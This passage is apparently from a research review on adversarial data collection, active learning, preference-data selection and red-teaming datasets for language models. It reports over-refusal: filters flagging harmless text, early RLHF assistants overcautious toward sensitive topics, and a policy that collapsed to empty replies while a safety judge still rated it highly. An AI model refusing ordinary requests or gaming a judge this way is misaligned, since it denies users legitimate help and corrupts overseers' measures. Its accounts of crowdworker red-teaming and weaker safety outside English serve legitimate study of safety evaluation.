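*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version of the process. In this version, annotators can find every kind of error a classifier makes and return a fair sample. Each new dataset combines the original data with the errors from every earlier round, and a classifier trained on it misclassifies at most a fraction ε of it. The final answer is a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds.

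Suppose the original data match real use, a perfect classifier exists, and every part of a dataset has equal weight. The first classifier errs on at most ε of cases. Half the next dataset consists of those errors, so the second classifier can get at most a fraction 2ε of them wrong. Both classifiers are then wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives limits of 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. A majority vote of the three is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens in at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1%, three rounds reduce the error to 0.11% or less.

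Further rounds may bring no improvement, because each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the data as failures accumulate. After enough rounds to give the dataset 100 equal parts, a classifier with 1% error could get every example in one part wrong, repeating errors that an earlier round had corrected. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the error of the vote can stay above ε²/8 regardless of how many rounds follow or how the developer weights the data. A more complicated design with nine rounds, which takes a vote over the results of other votes, can reduce the error to the order of ε³.

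The theorem shows only that progress can stall, so the team simulated the process 100 times on a set of small photographs and 50 times on a language inference dataset. In both cases a perfect solution existed, but the average error levelled off above zero. Wallace and colleagues' gains over 20 rounds do not contradict this, because their error rate started high and they trained a single model on all the data instead of taking a vote.

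Wrong labels make the problem worse, as they do in boosting. Shirali and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, cases with random labels can fill a substantial share of the data, leaving a smaller share for cases that a model could learn.

### Offensive language and hate speech

Two projects applied adversarial collection to judgements about what people should and should not say. In both, the model was a filter that labelled messages, so flagging a harmless message resembles over-refusal in a chat assistant.

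Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a filter trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger but that the filter would classify as safe. Nobody looked for harmless messages that the filter flagged. After each of three rounds, the team added 1,000 of the successful messages to the training data and retrained the filter. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model.

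The team added nine safe messages to both sets for every offensive one. The safe messages came from small talk between people getting to know each other. This gave the final training data a realistic-looking share of offensive messages, but probably few difficult safe ones.

The filter became much harder to fool. Workers could score up to five points for fooling it, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. But it also flagged more harmless comments on Wikipedia. The published precision and recall imply the following results for every 1,000 offensive comments in the Wikipedia test set.

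| Filter | Offensive comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 815 | 141 |
| With standard messages added | 820 | 178 |
| With adversarial messages added | 861 | 346 |

The adversarial messages helped the filter catch 46 more offensive comments than the original did, but also caused 205 more false alarms. A likely reason is that only 1 to 3% of these messages contained profanity, compared with 18% of the standard ones. The filter had to learn that ordinary words can be offensive, but had few examples to show when they are harmless. The team also tuned the final filter on adversarial validation data, which may account for part of the increase in false alarms.

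The improvement did not extend to replies in a conversation, which the three rounds had left out. The team next showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. A remark encouraging someone to go ahead, for instance, is harmless on its own but not as a reply to someone considering self-harm. In the third round, 18% of workers' messages had got past both the original filter and the latest one. When workers replied to a conversation, 77% of their messages got past both the original filter and the one from the third round. The falling scores in the earlier rounds had suggested steady progress, and only the new kind of test revealed the gap.

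In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators wrote both hateful text that a filter might miss and harmless text that it might flag. Over four rounds they produced 41,255 entries, including ones that failed to fool the filter. From the second round on, half the entries were other entries edited slightly to reverse the correct label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council.

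Hateful text made up 54% of the dataset and 65% of the first round, compared with 22% of the 11 existing datasets that trained the first filter. Even 22% was probably far above the rate in ordinary traffic. Vidgen and colleagues note that hate is rare online and that researchers often use keyword searches to find enough of it. They don't say how often it occurs, but hateful threats, a much narrower category, were very rare in the OpenAI sample described earlier.

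The effect of this imbalance changed over the rounds. Vidgen and colleagues tested each filter on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short texts designed to expose common mistakes. The second filter, trained on the older datasets and the first round, correctly classified 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the original filter did. After the following rounds, in which half the entries were harmless, the final filter correctly classified 95% of the hateful texts and 93% of the harmless ones. Searching for both kinds of mistake can therefore make a filter more accurate on both hateful and harmless text. But the team also gave annotators a list of known weaknesses that overlapped with those in HateCheck, so the test was not fully independent.

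A filter can score well on balanced or hate-heavy tests and still raise many false alarms in use. Suppose 1% of posts are hateful and the filter is as accurate as it was on HateCheck. Among 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 693, so only 12% of the flagged posts would be hateful. The filter would probably do better on ordinary posts, because the harmless texts in HateCheck are deliberately difficult, but measuring how much better would require a sample of real traffic.

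### Mixing in ordinary data

The most common remedy is to train on adversarial and ordinary data together. Bartolo and colleagues combined each of their adversarial sets with all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, or nearly nine ordinary questions for each adversarial one. The loss on SQuAD disappeared, with RoBERTa scoring between 86.5 and 86.7, compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone. On new questions that RoBERTa had previously answered incorrectly, the score rose from 26.7 to 45.9 when the mixture included training questions of the same kind.

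Nie and colleagues tested the value of adversarial examples by replacing part of the ordinary training data with the same number of them. Accuracy on the first adversarial round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on two ordinary datasets changed by at most half a percentage point. A model trained only on the adversarial data scored 83.5% on one of these ordinary datasets, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data, although the mixture was also much larger. Adding ordinary data also removed the overconfidence on ambiguous questions described earlier.

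For these reasons, Kiela and colleagues recommend mixing adversarially written examples with other data, preferably data that people produced naturally. They caution that the benefit may disappear if one kind of data greatly outnumbers the other.

The outside tests by Kaushik and colleagues are less reassuring. They added their new questions to 23,100 ordinary ones, about two for each new one. For BERT, this mixing reduced the average disadvantage of the questions that had fooled it from 9.8 to 6.1 percentage points. RoBERTa's average over the 12 outside datasets fell from 46.6% with the ordinary questions alone to 42.2% when the team added questions that had fooled BERT. The average was 47.0% when they instead added random questions from the same writers, and 47.7% when they added standard questions.

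A test on the original kind of data would have shown little of this loss. RoBERTa's score on validation questions from the same source as the 23,100 ordinary ones fell only from 73.5% to 72.6%, while its average on the other datasets fell by more than four points. The ordinary data had largely preserved the model's performance on the situations they covered.

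## Experiments in which a model chooses what people label

In active learning, the model, rather than a person trying to fool it, selects what people label, either from a pool of unlabelled examples or from replies it has just written. Researchers can test this cheaply by hiding the labels in an already labelled dataset and revealing only those for the examples the model selects. They then compare the result with the result from the same number of labels chosen at random.

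### Classifiers

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) ran this test in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* on four collections of short texts, including film reviews, product reviews and questions to sort by topic. They used three types of classifier and three selection rules, including uncertainty sampling and query by committee. In 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and training-set size, at least one rule beat random selection. But a developer has to pick a rule in advance, and individual rules beat random selection in only 60.9% of comparisons.

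Active learning did worse when one classifier chose the examples and another learned from them, beating random selection in only 37.5% of comparisons. In the worst case, a neural network reached 65% accuracy when trained on product reviews chosen by another network, compared with 74% when trained on random reviews. This kind of reuse is common because labelled datasets often outlast the models that selected them. Lowell and colleagues also point out that a developer needs a sizeable random sample to tell whether selection is working, which uses up the labels that selection was meant to save.

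Active learning worked better for finding names in text. Selected sentences were at least as useful as random ones in every comparison, even when a different model had chosen them. This may be because a sentence chosen for one name often contains others, a form of protection that Tomanek and colleagues described.

*Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) also reports more favourable results. It found that choosing the texts a neural classifier was least sure about (uncertainty sampling) was robust to sampling bias, and that small datasets chosen this way were effective for training larger models. Theory shows that uncertainty sampling can miss whole groups, but it does not always do so.

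As in Dasgupta's example, though, average accuracy could hide a missed group. One of the six question types in Lowell and colleagues' data has only 95 of the 5,952 questions. A classifier that got all 95 wrong would lose 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem, in which the model keeps selecting examples it can't learn. The study tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, using five models and four datasets. No method consistently beat random selection, even when the model started with labels for half the pool.

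To find out why, the team tracked the probability a model assigned to the right answer during training. For some questions, it stayed low throughout. Some of these required reading words in the picture, some required outside knowledge, and others, such as what is on a shelf, had several reasonable answers. The models remained unsure about these questions, so the selection methods kept choosing them. Active learning improved as the team removed more of them from the pool.

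A similar problem could arise with value judgements. If people are evenly split on a question, a model that has learned this will still look uncertain, and uncertainty sampling will keep selecting the question for labelling. The first labels are useful because they show how opinion divides, but later ones add little, and people could have labelled other situations instead.

### An early test with human preferences

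In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips of the agents and picked the better one. The researchers trained several reward predictors on these choices, then asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

The team tested this rule by replacing it with random selection. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent perform worse, and the team calls the rule a crude approximation. In another test, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, so the reward predictors had no labels for situations that agents reached later. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting labels as the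 agent's behaviour changed seems to have mattered more than choosing the most disputed pairs.

### Active and random selection in language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy writes several replies to each prompt during training, a judge compares some pairs of replies, and the policy trains on the results. The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following.

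All the judges were models. The labels came from a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork-Reward-V2), one specialised in safety (Beaver-7B), and three versions of GPT-5. The team ran each combination three times. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the same model before preference training, and how much accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

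The active method first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the policy gives its own replies low probability on average. It then picks the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives by comparing the policy with its reference model. The method therefore selects prompts for which the policy's output is uncertain, but pairs in which the implicit reward clearly favors one reply.

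Counting the published average win rates gives the following results.

| Setting | Combinations of model and judge | Random selection higher | Active selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. In the instruction-following test with the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% of comparisons after random selection and 49% after active selection, so active selection left it no better than before training.

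Active selection also took about 20 times as long. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. That is a long delay when software supplies the labels, but three extra minutes could be worthwhile if each label required a clinician's time and the selected labels were better.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because modern models already know a lot before preference training, and because replies from the current policy are informative without further selection. Vu and colleagues provide some independent support, having compared random selection with two earlier active methods on three models and three datasets. ActiveDPO, which favours pairs likely to change the policy in new ways, had a higher average reward than random selection in one of the nine combinations of model and dataset. APO, which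 favours pairs whose features leave the reward uncertain, did so in four.

The study by Oh and colleagues is good evidence against assuming that active selection reduces the number of labels needed, but it tested only one selection rule. A rule that chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed might behave differently. The study also measured overall win rates and general abilities, not coverage of values. Two policies could have the same win rate but differ in how they handle a type of request that makes up 1% of the test prompts.

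### When selection prevented collapse

The main exception is Gemma-2B in the harmlessness setting. With random selection, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points under Beaver and fell by 0.4 under DeBERTa. Active selection also had the higher win rate with both judges.

These averages probably reflect a few failed runs. For Gemma-2B under Beaver, the standard deviation across the three random-selection runs was 15.9 points. If one run lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing, the standard deviation would be similar, at 16.2, and the average loss would be 9.3. Active selection may have prevented a collapse, but with only three runs per combination, luck could explain much of the difference.

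Oh and colleagues say the benefit was much smaller for the other two models in this setting, but their figures include one similar case. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 11.5 points with random selection and 0.9 with active selection. In the instruction-following setting, the same model and judge produced the opposite result, a gain of 1.1 points with random selection and a loss of 9.4 with active selection. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points in six cases with random selection and three with active selection, so active selection may make collapse less likely but does not reliably prevent it.

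The collapses also show that a win rate can be a poor measure of a model's values. Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge gave shorter and shorter replies. By step 500 it returned an empty reply to all 16 test prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%. A judge trained to recognise safe replies may have preferred empty ones because they contain nothing harmful. Returning an empty reply to a harmless question would be an extreme case of over-refusal.

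### Which labelled pairs to keep

Other researchers start with preference data that already have labels and look for the most useful subset. Their recommendations seem to contradict each other.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend selecting preference pairs with a small implicit reward gap. Using a model already trained with DPO, they subtract the rejected reply's implicit reward from the chosen reply's and keep the tenth of the pairs with the lowest result. They argue that training changes a policy little when the policy already strongly agrees with the label.

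The rule ranks pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute size. The gap is negative when the selecting model prefers the reply that the label rejects, so the strongest contradictions rank first. If the selecting model contradicts at least 10% of the labels, the chosen tenth contains only contradictions. Qi and colleagues describe their pairs as boundary cases, and their theoretical argument assumes that gaps are not negative. In practice, the method may be closer to selecting pairs whose labels contradict the model.

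In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs. A model writes five replies to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability p that each reply beats each of the others. Preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)² over these comparisons. It is zero if the reward model rates the replies equally and approaches 0.25 if every comparison has a clear winner.

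Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Prompts with very low variance can therefore produce only small updates, though high variance does not guarantee a useful one. The limit grows more slowly than the variance. With the same constant, a variance of 0.25 is 250 times as large as one of 0.001, but its limit is only 6.3 times as large.

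This method favours prompts on which a model's replies vary in quality. In the paper's example, asking how to hack a computer can lead to anything from a refusal to harmful instructions, while asking whether the model is an AI assistant leads to nearly identical answers. But a model may also give similar replies that are all wrong. If it refused a harmless request every time, for example, the method would tend to drop that prompt.

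*Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples* (2025) recommends dropping the hardest examples. In experiments with four language models, overly difficult examples made alignment worse, and how much difficulty a model could handle depended on its capacity. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues keep pairs on which separate criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, favour the same reply.

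Published studies compare three of these methods with random selection on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to a set of instructions. The gains below are in percentage points of win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long replies. The studies use different models and data, so the gains are not comparable between rows.

| Study | What it keeps | Share kept | Models trained | Gain over random |
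|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Pairs with the lowest signed reward gap | 10% | One 8-billion-parameter model | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with the highest preference variance | 50% | An 8- and a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.2 to 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs on which criteria agree | 30% or 50% | One 8-billion-parameter model | 3.6 to 6.6 |

The first two methods conflict less than they appear to. In the comparison shown here, Guo and colleagues trained on the best and worst replies to each prompt, so their pairs had large gaps. The reward model that measured the variance also supplied the labels, so a pair with a tiny gap would have had an almost arbitrary label. Qi and colleagues used labels from people or other models, so a low gap meant that the selecting model had not predicted the label. Such a label could be new information or a mistake.

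The real conflict is over whether to keep hard pairs or drop them. Qi and colleagues compared their own method with the one from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which they describe as favouring pairs with a large margion and low reward-model uncertainty. Each method used a tenth of the data. On the same AlpacaEval measure, the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* matched random selection on one dataset and did worse on the other three. This shows that a small set of easy pairs was not very useful, but not that dropping the hardest examples from a large dataset would be harmful. Whether it would be harmful probably also depends on how many of the hard pairs have wrong labels.

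Both Qi and Guo report that training on a tenth of the data can work better than training on all of it. Guo and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The model trained on the top tenth of prompts had a corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model trained on the full dataset. They did not include a random tenth in this comparison, so training on less data could explain some of the gain. They also call the labels human annotations, although GPT-4 produced the ratings.

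In Qi and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on the selected tenth of the data had better overall scores than those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but did worse on reasoning questions on three of them. The largest difference was on the RLHFlow dataset, where reasoning accuracy was 70% with the selected pairs and 76% with random ones. On the Skywork dataset, it was 61% with the selected tenth, 63% with a random tenth and 84% with all the data, so most of the loss came from using less data, and selection made it slightly worse.

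### Longer answers

Reward models tend to score long replies higher regardless of quality, and using them to choose data can pass this bias on. Zhang and colleagues train a small reward model for each criterion and use these models to estimate whether the criteria agree about a pair. If all the reward models favour length, the criteria will appear to agree whenever the longer reply won. The selected data will then contain too many such pairs, and a policy trained on them may learn to favour longer replies.

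Zhang and colleagues correct for length bias by balancing the reward models' training data between pairs where the longer reply won and pairs where the shorter one did. They also add a length term to the reward models' loss and subtract its effect when estimating agreement. Selection without these corrections produced a worse policy, which is evidence that the bias affected the selection, although the overall scores do not show how much longer the policy's replies became.

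The method of Qi and colleagues also selects longer replies. In the Skywork data, chosen replies averaged 2,057 tokens (words or parts of words) in the full dataset and 2,198 in the selected tenth, while rejected replies averaged 2,337 and 2,506. Both kinds were about 7% longer in the selected tenth. Rejected replies were still longer than chosen ones, so selection favoured long texts here without teaching the model to prefer the longer reply.

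The signed gap may explain this. Implicit reward is summed over tokens, so long replies can have more extreme gaps. Selecting gaps near zero would tend to exclude them, but selecting the lowest values would favor long pairs with strongly negative gaps. Length alone accounts for only part of the method's benefit. The reward model's overall score was 71.9% with random pairs, 73.0% with the longest tenth of the pairs, and 75.9% with pairs chosen by the reward-gap method.

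### Searching around errors and filtering for agreement

The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline described earlier searches for new data around its reward model's errors, so one known error can reveal others. But these searches must start from a labelled error. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a kind of request that is missing from the labelled data, such requests could enter the data only through the smaller searches around correct judgements. The reward models' strong benchmark results do not directly measure the benefit of searching around errors, because they reflect the retrieval, the careful relabelling and the size of the dataset together.

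Filtering for agreement can also distort coverage. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference for only 70 to 80% of pairs. They then combined the datasets, keeping only pairs where the reward model agreed with the recorded preference, the prompt was well written and the chosen reply scored high enough. The combined dataset was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

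An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the filtered mixture averaged 54.2% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for one trained on TuluDPO. But it scored lower on following instructions (79.4% compared with 80.4%) and on one programming test (65.6% compared with 67.2%). Djuhera and colleagues looked for a cause using a language model's earlier sorting of the prompts by task, and found that filtering had reduced the share of prompts that asked for information or required reasoning.

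The team then added about 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, for which it accepted prompts of average quality. Both scores rose above those for TuluDPO, to 81.1% and 69.1%, and the overall average reached 56.0%.

The published task shares are not fully consistent. According to the paper, the last step raised the share of information-seeking prompts from 33.4% to 38.7%, but adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 cannot change a share that much. The benchmark scores are better evidence, and they suggest that a filter can remove useful kinds of task while improving the average, and that a developer who records the task types can partly repair the loss.

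### Tracking coverage for each objective

The method of Vu and colleagues tracks coverage separately for each objective. It treats "which reply is more helpful?" and "which reply is less harmful?" as separate questions about the same pair. When a helpfulness label would give the policy little new information but a harmlessness label would give it a lot, the method can request only the harmlessness label.

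The record for each objective is a matrix V, which starts as a constant times the identity matrix. For each possible label, a vector g describes how the label is expected to change the policy. The score described earlier equals √(gᵀV⁻¹g), and when the method requests the label, it adds ggᵀ to V for that objective. If V starts at 1 in some direction and g has length 0.5 in that direction, the first such label scores 0.5. After ten identical labels, V has grown to 3.5 in that direction and the score has fallen to 0.27, while the score for the other objective has not changed.

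The benefit was clearest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows each policy's average reward on the objective where it did worse.

| Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | Separate coverage records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.43 | 1.58 | 1.96 | 6.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.79 | 1.34 | 5.30 | 7.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.54 | 8.42 | 7.64 | 9.13 |

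With Qwen3.5-9B, ActiveDPO and APO made the policy less harmful but also less helpful. The method with separate records improved both.

Vu and colleagues also tested a version of the method that leaves out pairs on which objectives conflict. The average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without this restriction, conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60% of the selected pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF, and as many as 80% in some rounds on a dataset with five objectives. One reason the method selects so many is that a policy has only one preference between two replies. If one objective favours the first reply with a probability of 0.8 and another favours it with a probability of 0.2, the policy's own probability must differ from at least one of them by 0.3 or more, so the policy should be able to learn from at least one of the labels.

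Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Vu and colleagues about conflicting pairs, but they trained differently. They pooled labels for different criteria and applied ordinary DPO without identifying the criterion behind each label, so conflicting labels looked like noise. Vu and colleagues kept the objectives separate and used a training method designed to balance them. Whether conflicting pairs help or harm may therefore depend on whether the data record the criterion for each label.

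The gains were smaller with more objectives. On the dataset with five, the average reward rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points over random selection, from about 68 or 69. The published uncertainty covers repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs, whose results varied greatly in some of the experiments by Oh and colleagues. Reward models supplied both the training labels and the main test scores, so a policy could gain by learning their errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the policies with separate coverage records also won more often when judged by GPT-4o, which supplied no training labels. With Llama-3.2-3B, the policy with separate records won 76% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 67% for random selection. With Gemma-3-4B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

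## What red-teaming datasets contain and leave out

Most of the experiments so far compared selected data with a pool or control group that the researchers already had. Red teaming a chat assistant has no such pool. The testers invent the prompts, so the data cover whatever they think of and feel able to write. An audit can still show who the testers were, which harms they looked for, and whether the data include good replies and harmless requests as well as attacks.

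### One large public dataset

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on language models built by Anthropic. Each attack is a conversation in which a crowdworker tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful. Workers chose their own topics after seeing a short list of examples. Nearly half the attacks (17,739) targeted a single model, because Anthropic needed them to train a reward model for harmlessness. The failures in the data are therefore largely that model's.

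The team recruited 324 workers in the United States, and about 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks. Those 50 averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template with a word or two changed. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none were under 25, two were 65 or older, and one identified as Hispanic. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share.

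Reviewers read 1,000 of the attacks and gave each up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were among the rare topics. The tag "other" was also common, so the 20 topics did not fully describe what workers had written.

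The instructions given to red-teamers may partly explain how often each topic appears in the data. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged workers to pick topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This protected the workers, but it probably also steered them away from subjects such as self-harm, where a bad reply can do the most damage. A topic's share of the data is therefore a poor measure of how often users raise it or how serious a failure would be.

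Some gaps were unrelated to distress. The models had learned from computer code, but the team saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. Anthropic staff had informally found kinds of attack that do not appear in the dataset. Workers asked about weapons and drugs, but the team did not know whether they had the expertise to judge how dangerous the replies were.

The dataset includes both successful and failed attacks. Workers rated only about 35% of their attempts as successes, but people often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the original workers and three reviewers scored 0.32 using a five-point scale and 0.49 when attempts were classed only as successes or failures.

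### Continuing with the worse reply

Anthropic's way of collecting these conversations also affected which replies the data contain. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that workers saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue with. Workers asking for help chose the more helpful reply, while those red teaming chose the more harmful one to explore how badly the model might behave.

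Suppose that 10% of a model's replies to a harmful request are excellent, meaning that they decline, explain why, and offer something useful instead. A red-teaming worker who continues from the worse of two replies will continue from an excellent one only when both are excellent, which happens 1% of the time. A worker who always chose the better reply would continue from an excellent one 19% of the time. After the first turn, nearly every red-teaming conversation contains a less than excellent reply, and all later comparisons in the conversation follow that reply.

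Excellent replies still enter the data as the reply in a pair that the worker did not choose, labeled less harmful. But a flat refusal gets the same label when the other reply is harmful. The comparisons are therefore clear evidence that refusing is better than complying, but much weaker evidence about the best way to refuse. Bai and colleagues conclude that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

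Bai and colleagues found that their early models were overcautious. They think refusal was easier to learn than helpfulness, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request. Many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. During reinforcement learning, the policy's helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range of the comparison data, but its harmlessness scores rose to the top of that range, where there were few human comparisons to guide the reward model.

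Increasing the share of ordinary requests for help in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also recommend having workers continue the conversation with the better reply. This can be difficult. In an early trial, some workers were confused by having to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes. Bai and colleagues' explanation of the cause is plausible, but they did not test it by training a separate model on each kind of data.

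### How dataset builders decide which harms count

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews cover public datasets better than companies' internal practices.

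People who reused a dataset usually inherited its list of harms. They also ranked the harms when deciding what to sample. One participant used mostly requests for illegal advice because they considered that category the most important and "most straightforward", and they thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Those who built datasets from scratch made similar choices. A team studying stigmas kept the ones that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

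Another participant used one classifier to find hostile prompts in conversation logs, then kept only those whose replies a second classifier marked as harmful. This method selects examples based on a verdict produced by software. A harm that either classifier misses cannot enter such a dataset, however often it occurs.

Participants often judged diversity by the same lists of risks. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, but this doesn't show that the taxonomy is complete or that the examples within a category differ. Another found that many entries in a popular dataset were rewordings of the same harmful action. A participant who had run public red-teaming competitions was more cautious, saying, "You can never say this is representative".

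The most obvious omission was harms that depend on who the user is. Participants generally assessed risks for an unspecified average person and did not consider groups such as children or older adults. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, which cannot reveal harm that builds up over a conversation. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. OpenAI, however, involved more than 170 clinicians in its work on sensitive conversations, so this last finding does not hold for every developer.

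The interviews describe how people build datasets. They do not measure whether models trained on those datasets treat the missing groups worse.

### Tests written for one population and used for another

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this kind of mismatch the threat-model coverage gap. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers. The gap is the difference between the users its writers had in mind and the system's actual users.

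Gaikwad is replying to studies in which automated red teaming finds more failures than people do, and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts those results but points out that they come from benchmarks with a fixed list of harms. A better search finds more failures within the list without adding to it. Most standard lists are in English and reflect American and British law and institutions.

Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are a precedent from medicine. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for the people in the sample, but it didn't show how accurate the devices would be for anyone else. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

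Gaikwad then ran a small test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and software translated them into five other languages. A second model labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table shows how many it labelled unsafe.

| Language | 50 standard requests | 25 requests with added context | Share of all 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
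| English | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 10.7% |

The requests were the same in every language, so each unsafe reply in another language was to a request that the model handled safely in English. If language made no difference, five such cases and none in the other direction would occur about 1 time in 32, and eight would occur 1 time in 256. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern as a whole. Labelling errors are a more serious possibility, because no native speaker checked the replies and the model that labelled them may be less reliable outside English.

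The result also supports a narrower claim than Gaikwad's. All 75 requests were translations of harms already on an English list, so the test shows that safe behaviour in English did not fully carry over to other languages, but not that the list lacks whole categories of harm. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that Gaikwad cites, is more relevant to whether categories are missing, because 155 experts from African countries wrote its queries. UbuntuGuard found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

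Developers can also learn about missing harms from incidents after release. Gaikwad thinks this helps but doubts it closes the gap, because the main public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news. Researchers could test the argument by comparing local evaluators with automated attackers restricted to an English-centred list. If the automated attackers found locally specific harms as often as the local evaluators did, the central claim would be wrong.

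### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Red-teaming data can also leave out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a novelist's question about how doctors recognise a poisoning. Over-refusal means declining such requests because of that resemblance.

Suppose a safety dataset contains 1,000 requests that mention poison, and 990 of them come from testers seeking harmful advice. In real use, 990 of every 1,000 such requests might come from parents, pet owners, students and novelists. A model that refuses all of them would respond correctly to 99% of the requests in the dataset but only 1% of those in real use. More red-teaming prompts would not reveal the mistake. In the tests by Ganguli and colleagues, the models that were hardest to attack tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers.

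*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found the same side effect in models that reason before answering. Most of the models it tested showed pronounced over-refusal after safety training. Models trained with one method refused harmful requests at high rates but also refused many more ordinary ones, while another method led to fewer refusals of ordinary requests but gave little protection.

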